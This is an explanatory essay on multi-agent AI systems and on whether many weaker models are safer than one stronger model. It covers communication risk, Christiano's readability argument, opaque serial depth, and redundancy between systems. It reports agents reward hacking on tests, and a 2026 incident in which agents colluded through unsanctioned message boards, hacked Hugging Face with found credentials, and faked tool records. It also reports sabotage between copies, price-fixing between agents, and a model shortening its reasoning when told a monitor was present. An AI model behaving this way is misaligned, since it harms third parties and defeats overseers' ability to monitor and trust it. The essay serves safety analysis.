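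The agents developed their methods on chat tasks, and the methods didn't always work on other tasks. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics but only 0.47 on programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so a better trial might have a different result. But Anthropic also says the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

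Some agents tried to cheat. On mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student pick it, which bypassed the teacher. Another found it could run programs against tests to learn the correct answers. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and concludes that people still need to inspect both results and methods.

Anthropic had also chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective score that the agents could check after each attempt. That score depends on knowing the correct answers, which people may not have when supervising a model more capable than they are. The Claude agents were also far stronger than either model in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that large numbers of weak agents can supervise a strong one. Anthropic expects that checking automated research could become a bigger bottleneck than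 producing ideas, and warns that future methods may be too strange for people to verify.

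## What have large groups of cooperating agents done?

The nine agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment read each other's results, so they are a different kind of system from 64 separate attempts at one bug. Parallel instances can be arranged in three ways. Separate instances never communicate, and each acts alone. Merged instances also work independently, but a vote, a verifier or a lead agent combines their outputs. Communicating instances exchange messages or share memory, so what one writes can change what another does next.

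### Why communication changes the risk

The coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, assumes separate instances. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. The chance that at least one finds it is about 63%, whether or not they can communicate afterwards. If they can't communicate, one agent gets out on average. If any agent that finds the way out tells the others and they all use it, about 632 get out on average, because there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 get out.

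Communicating agents can also combine partial successes. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an agent has an independent 10% chance of completing each one. A single agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five, and the chance that at least one of a hundred separate agents does so is about 0.1%. If the hundred agents can share their results, they need only one success at each step, and their chance of completing the attack is over 99.9%. Real steps are rarely this easy to hand over, but the example shows how much an estimate from separate runs can understate the chance of success.

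The probability p may itself change when agents communicate. An agent that would never look for a way out might still use one that another agent offers, and testing a single instance doesn't measure this. Messages can also reduce risk, for example if one agent talks another out of a harmful plan.

### What groups add and what they cost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with small groups that had the same prompts and tools. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in four kinds of group. In "independent" groups, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them or taking a vote. "Centralized" groups have a lead agent that assigns the work and combines the results. Agents in "decentralized" groups debate each other, and "hybrid" groups have both a lead agent and some direct messages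 between agents.

The researchers gave a single agent more rounds of reasoning to match the total available to a group. This probably didn't equalize compute, because they also report that groups used between 58% (independent) and 515% (hybrid) more tokens than a single agent.

| Average success | One agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
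| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Groups did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while others looked at regulation and operations. They did worst on Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A centralized group split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting was necessary.

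Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, groups did about as well as single agents, but they tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Weaker models succeed less often alone, so they might gain more from working in a group, but a low success rate doesn't guarantee a gain. On command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 34% of the time, independent groups 35% and centralized groups 28%. The journal version of the study is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

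The paper also reports that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They don't measure how often the final result is wrong. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and independent groups on 37.0%, so the groups failed only about 1.2 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups, such as efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant effect on success. The independent groups also had no verifier, so their poor results aren't evidence against repeated attempts with a good test.

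Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a larger gain. A Claude Opus 4 lead agent divided each question among Claude Sonnet 4 agents, which searched in parallel and reported back to it. On Anthropic's internal test, this system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. For example, it found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

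That comparison doesn't hold compute equal. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent systems used about 3.75 times as many tokens as the single agents. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may have come from using more inference compute. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that one agent couldn't simply use the same number of tokens in a single context, because models don't yet handle such long texts well enough.

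Anthropic also found that replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question or had several agents repeat the same search. Anthropic considered the design a poor fit for most programming tasks because they had fewer parts that agents could work on separately.

Adding agents keeps increasing the total number of tokens used. On the web-development tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups.

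In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic asked a group of 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. The group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token.

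However, about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so running both would find more than running either one alone. The communicating agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw.

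### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other began cooperating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

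OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. It had started tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The benchmark's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some of them noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used, and the agents turned that service into a message board.

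According to OpenAI, agents had already been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI erased one on 6 July when it reset the service, and restarted its experiments the next day. By the evening of 8 July, agents in the new runs had created two more. The agent that started the main one didn't know about the other.

Over 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours, and by 13 July agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials and shared them. The next day the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. They gained access to private repositories and database records. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know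 why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

The attack began because the agents mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained in the wrong way. They had concluded this after reading the paper on ExploitGym, but OpenAI hadn't set up that check. Within hours of creating the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, and they could have passed by submitting those answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

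METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had more than one motive. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely. Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

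The board let agents do things they could not have done in separate attempts. An agent stops running soon after it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns about how the answer is scored. Agents used the board to arrange for information from the scoring process to reach other agents after they themselves had stopped. Some also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, occasionally under pressure from other agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and about a third of the agents in a small random sample had received work traceable to that agent.

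Most agents that joined the attack knew it was outside their task, but the group's behaviour seems to have made it easier to continue. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally restrained each other. When one asked whether it could use a hacked account to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

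The agents also made their work harder to oversee. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands or their results. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. The model made errors, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

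METR warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and that some of the joint work may have distracted agents from their goal. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR still thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run.

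### Would weaker models do the same?

About 95% of the agents in the incident were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Because both models were strong, the incident shows what numbers and communication can add to strong models, but it doesn't show that a thousand weak ones could have carried out the same attack. It also can't be used to compare the two models, because the public report doesn't include how many instances of each OpenAI started.

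Some of the conditions don't depend on how strong the model is. Copies of any model, weak or strong, share the same weights, so they tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. In an early version of one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents building a game chose the same name for their branch of the code. Shared habits may also help copies understand each other. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, possibly because the agents were similar models working on similar tasks.

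A shared goal can come from the task. The ExploitGym agents had different programs to attack, but they all believed they faced the same scorer. Training may also have contributed. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, though METR didn't investigate whether this explained their behaviour. A developer could also train a weaker model to collaborate.

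Whether agents share a communication channel depends mostly on the computer systems around them. Weaker models might be less likely to discover an unintended channel, but many multi-agent systems include a channel by design. Ordinary data can also serve as a channel. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers, the agents soon agreed on minimum prices in private messages. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

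Weaker models often can't use these conditions well. In the search for security flaws, 45 Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws, while 45 Mythos Preview agents in the same set-up found 266. In another experiment, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game together. All the games were bad, but some models collaborated better than others. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents collaborated well while working on the same files, so a model's ability to collaborate doesn't depend only on its general strength.

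The task also affects how well agents cooperate. Anthropic used the same model, Opus 4.6, in the nine-agent supervision experiment, where sharing results on a forum worked well. Each of those agents could test an idea alone, while the game's programmers had to fit their code together.

Weaker models were also worse at combining what they knew. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, and divided the facts so that those all four agents had favored the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5, one of the strongest models in the study, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In a related test, a single agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied most often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85%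 of the time, compared with about 62% for the Sonnet models.

Groups that cooperate badly can still do damage. In another test, Anthropic asked three instances of the same model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, instances began to sabotage the others' work, for example by disabling their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one instance had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

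## Are many weaker systems safer than one stronger system of equal capability?

A developer can use one strong model for a job, or a weaker model that reasons for longer or runs in many copies. If both do the job equally well, the weaker model usually needs more inference compute and may cost more. The Hugging Face incident can't show which design is safer, because its agents were both numerous and strong. The best-known argument for weaker models predates today's reasoning models.

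### Christiano's argument

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped set up the evaluation team that became METR, argued that agents built from language models are an unusually safe route to powerful AI. He had a particular kind of agent in mind. Each call to the model solves a task that people can understand, and the calls pass on their results in a form that people can read. His argument has three premises:

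1. Better ways of combining model calls let developers reach a given capability with weaker models.
2. The risk that a model deceives its developers grows with the complexity of what they train end to end, that is, as a whole and on its final results.
3. Readable interfaces between the parts let people inspect the system and intervene in it.

If all three hold, the safer of two equally capable systems is the one that relies more on combining calls and less on a large model.

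Weaker models can reach a stronger model's capability, within limits. On a science test, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could match a stronger one by using about 14 times as many tokens, but extra attempts don't help on tasks that a model has no chance of solving.

The claim about deception concerns models that behave well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Christiano thought such deception was less likely when people design the interfaces between calls than when training shapes them. Suppose one call diagnoses the sales-tax bug and another writes the repair. The diagnosis is ordinary text if nobody trains the two together, but training them together on whether the repair works could gradually turn it into a code that only the second call can decode. A thousand copies of a weak model therefore add no complexity in Christiano's sense, as long as nobody trains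 them as a group.

Readable interfaces would let a programmer check the diagnosis and reject it before any code changes. Christiano also pointed out that such an agent chooses steps a person would rate highly, so nobody has to give it a measurable goal it could game. He thought these agents might become as useful as people before there were serious problems with reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developer didn't intend.

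### Language agents and AI services

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) makes a similar case. Its "language agents" repeatedly call a language model to pursue goals that someone has written down in ordinary language. An observer can predict what such an agent will do from what it seems to believe and want, much as we predict people.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this helps with three problems. The first is reward misspecification, where training rewards something other than what the developer wanted. The second is goal misgeneralization, where a model learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behavior elsewhere. The third is that people can't interpret what a model is doing. In an early version of their argument, they estimated that this would make a misalignment catastrophe about ten times less likely,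 assuming that someone builds human-level AI.

A written goal doesn't replace the underlying model's existing tendencies. Each agent in the Hugging Face incident had a written task to break into one program, and nobody reading that task would have expected an attack on another company. The agents' reasoning was much more informative, and METR used it to reconstruct their motives afterwards.

The idea that general capability needn't come from a single agent goes back further, to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which questioned the usual picture of superintelligence as one rational agent pursuing its own goals. A later summary of the work describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, which can include AI research. In an EA Global talk published under the same title in 2018, Drexler called agents useful products of this technology, but not its centre.

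LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time, unlike an agent with open-ended goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face nearly met this definition, since each had one task and a limited budget. But they took on work for one another, so the limits on each agent's job did not limit what the group did.

### Habryka's reply

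Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that agents would stay as readable as Christiano hoped. At the time, dividing a task among several model calls rarely beat a good prompt, and Auto-GPT, a popular program that had a model set itself subtasks, did not really work. Habryka expected developers to instead use reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks and reward the final result. He thought training that favours short answers was already pushing models to plan internally. He considered agents trained end to end to be among the worst ways for AI to develop, because they would be hard to audit or align.

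Christiano answered that language models were succeeding mainly by imitating the steps of human thought. He expected growing gaps between how well models did when answering immediately, when using a chain of thought and when using tools. He thought end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference, and that even models trained that way would keep using steps that people could follow, at least on the surface. He gave a 50% chance that dividing work among calls with separate contexts would help about as much as chain of thought had. He also said the dispute mattered little to his main claim, which was about better scaffolds, not better training.

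Another participant mentioned Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft reasonably well and got worse when researchers removed parts of its scaffold. Habryka accepted the example but guessed that, to solve the same problem, OpenAI would mostly use reinforcement learning and the scaffold would hardly matter.

### What happened next

Habryka was right about training. Since o1, leading developers have used reinforcement learning to make models reason at length, and the jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests the gains are much more than marginal.

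Results on dividing work among agents are mixed. Dividing work helped Anthropic's research system a great deal, but in the broader comparison by Kim and colleagues, groups of agents did only about as well as single agents.

Christiano's prediction that reasoning would stay readable has held up better. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) judged in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that reasoning training had so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining had. They concluded that the chain of thought was probably still quite interpretable, but that much more reasoning training could change this.

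GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability suggests that the change may have begun. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes a test in which telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called monitorability fragile and said it is getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

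Reward hacking appeared earlier than Christiano expected. Agents cheated in Anthropic's supervision experiment, and the Hugging Face attack began as an attempt to cheat on a test. His forecast might still be right if these models already count as being as useful as people, which they are for some tasks but not for most jobs. The models had also been trained in the way Habryka predicted, so their behaviour is weak evidence about agents whose parts never had that training. Christiano's claim about that safer kind of agent is now hard to test because developers routinely use reinforcement learning.

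Readable interfaces also help only if someone reads them. The agents in the July attack planned it in text on a shared board. A comment under the same blog post quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI as saying the company had mistakenly thought its sandbox was good enough to prevent outside harm. According to the comment, OpenAI monitored reasoning only in runs that went through its Codex application, so it did not monitor reasoning in any reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

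### How much reasoning can a model leave unwritten?

Christiano's argument is weaker if a model can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. Habryka pointed out that a model forced to answer with its next token still gets most questions right. Another participant replied by citing research in which models could not reliably combine even two facts this way. Both may be right, since a model can memorise an answer that it couldn't work out in one step.

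Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to measure how much serial computation an architecture allows without readable text. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the operations along the longest path from one piece of readable text to the next. They call this number the opaque serial depth. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to it. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs.

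For Google's Gemma 3 models, the researchers calculated upper limits on depth from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, so the limit was only 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times as many parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with about 11 billion active parameters had a limit of 4,096, less than half that of the ordinary 12-billion-parameter Gemma, though the researchers calculated it for a much shorter text.

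Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, make the definition of readable text more precise. A model's tokens count if it learned their ordinary meanings in pretraining and the developer has not since added new kinds of output or trained it to use the tokens as a code for something else. For a standard Transformer, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

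where L is the number of layers, d the width of the model and S the number of tokens it reads, with both logarithms rounded up. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical 80-layer model from the first section, with a width of 8,192 and a text of a million tokens.

| System | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| A model with half the layers and half the width | 3,400 |
| The 80-layer model | 7,120 |
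| 100 copies that exchange text | 7,120 |
| The 80-layer model, with its layers run ten times per token | 71,200 |
| A chain of 100 copies that pass on internal numbers instead of text | 712,000 |

By this measure, whether models use text or internal numbers matters far more than model size. Many weaker models have a modest advantage over one stronger model, but only if they communicate in text. Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and they expect depth to grow slowly unless developers change the architecture.

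Small increases in the number of layers may still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without writing out its reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The researchers who made the estimate aren't very confident in it.

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture* quotes Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In an informal test in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Astra could handle tasks about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, and four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could, with no written reasoning. The post concludes that depth is a poor guide to hidden reasoning, but a sevenfold increase is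 close to what the 1.3 estimate predicts for twice the layers. Better training since GPT-4 could also explain some of the increase, and running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones.

Making a model larger also moves computation out of the text. Raschka's analysis of Astra's reported design compares the effect of looping to that of switching from GPT-5.6 Luna to the larger Sol. Because larger models do less of their computation in text, this supports Christiano's preference for weaker models, as does OpenAI's finding that a smaller model reasoning for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one of equal capability.

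The measure shows how much reasoning a model could hide, not how much it does hide. It doesn't account for whether training has made the written reasoning misleading or garbled, or for how much hidden reasoning a dangerous plan requires. After the Hugging Face incident, the post on Astra's architecture lowered its estimate of that requirement, because an agent that can fake the record of a tool call could do its further planning inside that call. One commenter objected that nobody had been monitoring those agents, so the agents hadn't evaded any oversight. If a harmful plan needs only a little hidden reasoning, though, a weaker model may be able to manage it too.

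### Can the systems keep each other in check?

Many systems might also be safer because if one goes wrong, the others could stop it. The blogger quevivasbien built a simple model of this idea in *“Redundant” AI alignment*. The model assumes that people have created superhuman AI and mostly solved the problem of aligning it, so it shows only how much redundancy adds to safety, not whether weak systems are safer than a strong one.

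There are n systems, each with a capability drawn independently from the same distribution. Each has a probability p of turning against human interests. If one with capability x does so, M of the others can shut it down if

a × M^(−c) × (sum of the capabilities of the M systems) > x

Here c measures how much capability the systems lose by collaborating, and a is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching an escapee. The systems choose the team that gives the highest value on the left. If c is 0.5, a hundred equal systems working together have the combined capability of ten. If c is 1 or more, collaborating doesn't help. If escaping and catching are also equally hard, the strongest system escapes whenever it turns. The risk is then p for any number of systems, unless stronger systems are more likely to turn, in which case it grows with n.

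Since nobody knows these values, quevivasbien used a range for each, with p averaging 5%. Early on, when the systems had similar capabilities, the chance of catastrophe was at most 15% with ten systems and at most 1% with 200, each with 95% confidence. Later, after improvements had compounded and the systems' capabilities had diverged, the chance was still quite likely to be above 10%, even with 200 systems.

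The difference comes from how far the strongest system is ahead of the others. In the early scenario, the best of 200 systems is typically about 15 times as capable as the median. In the later one, it is about 5,000 times as capable, so the others can rarely stop it.

Copies of one model would avoid this problem, because identical weights give them roughly equal capabilities. With c at 0.5 and a at its median of 0.37, eight copies could always stop a ninth. But copies are likely to fail together. If the same flaw makes them all go rogue at once, none is left to help stop them, and the risk stays at 5% however many there are. Using different models makes a shared failure less likely but allows one to become more capable than the rest. quevivasbien acknowledges that the mathematical model leaves out cooperation between rogue systems. In the Hugging Face incident, agents joined the attack far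 more often than they restrained one another.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a proposal to rely on different AI systems rather than copies of one. The researchers argue that any AI powerful enough to count as general will do things nobody planned for, so perfect alignment is mathematically impossible to guarantee. They recommend an ecosystem of AIs with different goals and values, in which none dominates and each can counteract the others' extremes.

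To test this, the researchers gave models different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, and tried to push them towards extreme positions on ethical questions. GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions but also hard to correct once they went wrong. Open models were easier to influence and produced a wider range of views, which the researchers consider more resilient.

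This is weak evidence for the proposal. Failure may be unlikely even if a guarantee is impossible, and the test measured what models said, not whether one could stop another from acting. A model that its peers can easily influence is also easier for an attacker to influence. Real diversity may also be hard to get, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even across developers.

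### Comparing the two designs by threat

The table compares one stronger model with many weaker instances that communicate in text and can together do the same work. A verdict is marked "measured" if an experiment compared something close to the two designs at equal capability, and "argued" if there are reasons for it but no such experiment.

| Threat | Safer design | What the verdict depends on | Status |
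|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden intentions | Weaker models | Nobody trains the group end to end | Argued |
| Accidents | Unclear | Whether errors are independent and a vote comes before any action | Unknown |
| Misuse | The stronger model | The developer restricts it, while anyone can download the weaker ones | Argued |
| Theft | Weaker models | Inference stays expensive for the thief | Argued |
| Oversight of one model that reasons for longer | Weaker model | Its reasoning stays readable | Measured |
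| Oversight of a communicating group | Unclear | Whether monitors can follow all the messages | Unknown |

The argument that weaker systems are less likely to hide bad intentions rests on Christiano's claim that deception depends on the complexity of what developers train. OpenAI's monitorability test supports part of this argument, because more of a smaller model's reasoning was visible. But the test didn't show that smaller models have fewer bad intentions to hide.

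The evidence on accidents is mixed. Voting among instances that fail independently makes harm less likely, but acting on every output makes it more likely. None of the voting experiments compared a group to a stronger model of the same accuracy.

The conclusion about misuse would change if both designs were equally restricted or equally open. It rests on cases like Kimi K3, the open model that can complete a simulated network attack if an attacker pays for enough runs. Better alignment wouldn't prevent such misuse, and the critic Yum argues that it could make misuse worse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a malicious user. Kirk-Giannini shares many of these concerns but replies that the paper on language agents claimed only that such agents reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

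The extra inference a weaker model needs is only a modest obstacle to a thief, who can copy or rebuild the scaffold. A smaller set of weights is also easier to steal.

The only measured advantage comes from one family of OpenAI models and applies to one instance at a time. A group of instances produces more text and can spread a plan over many conversations that may each look harmless, so a monitor would have to track how those conversations connect.

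### Cost, speed and the pull towards stronger models

Developers usually put their strongest model in a better scaffold, and a comparison at equal capability doesn't account for this. Christiano accepted that progress on agents would increase overall investment in AI, but he tolerated this because he thought neglecting agents might be dangerous. If developers spent billions on models and only millions on scaffolds, a small later investment in scaffolds could suddenly make existing models much more capable.

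He guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He valued the later time more because he expected safety research and policy to advance faster once people had powerful systems to study. He was still ambivalent about whether improving agents was good overall.

A weaker model that reasons for longer can cost more per job than a stronger one, even at a lower price per token, and monitoring the longer reasoning adds to the cost. A developer might accept this for a few sensitive jobs, such as safety research, but if it also used weaker models for everything else, competitors using stronger ones would have lower costs.

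Waiting time is a separate problem. If the weaker model generates tokens three times as fast but needs 14 times as many in one chain of thought, an answer that takes the stronger model ten minutes takes the weaker one about 47. Running instances in parallel avoids the delay only if the work can be divided or a verifier can pick out a good attempt. A comment on the argument by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raised the same concern about speed, along with the question of attacks on the underlying model, which Christiano's earlier proposals had addressed with burdensome precautions. Every copy has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one copy may work on all of them.

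For some jobs, weaker systems can't yet replace a stronger one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. More runs or a better scaffold might eventually let Sol succeed, but until someone shows that, a customer who needs the job done has to use the stronger model.

The most serious practical problem is distillation, because a developer can train a new model on the answers that the slow, readable system produces. Christiano himself recommended this, since he doubted that human-level AI with chain of thought would be competitive enough without it. To keep the process safe, he favoured rewarding a model for steps that an overseer approves in advance, regardless of what happens afterwards. For the sales-tax bug, the overseer would read the proposed repair and rate it. Rewarding every repair that passes the tests would also reward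 tricks that pass them without fixing the bug.

Christiano guessed that this method would be about 30% less likely to be hopelessly uncompetitive than simply imitating good examples. But he thought there was a good chance that developers would still have to reward some results, as they often do now.

Measuring opaque depth wouldn't reveal this loss of readable steps. Sheffield and colleagues note that a developer can train a model to combine several written steps into a single pass without changing its opaque depth, because the layers stay the same. They do ask companies to disclose any training on answers from much deeper models. Such training might pass on skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text.

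A limit on model size would not prevent distillation either, because a developer can distil the results of inference-time compute back into a model of the same size, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Christiano preferred such a limit to a ban on reinforcement learning, which would require authorities to watch every use of AI, not just large training runs.
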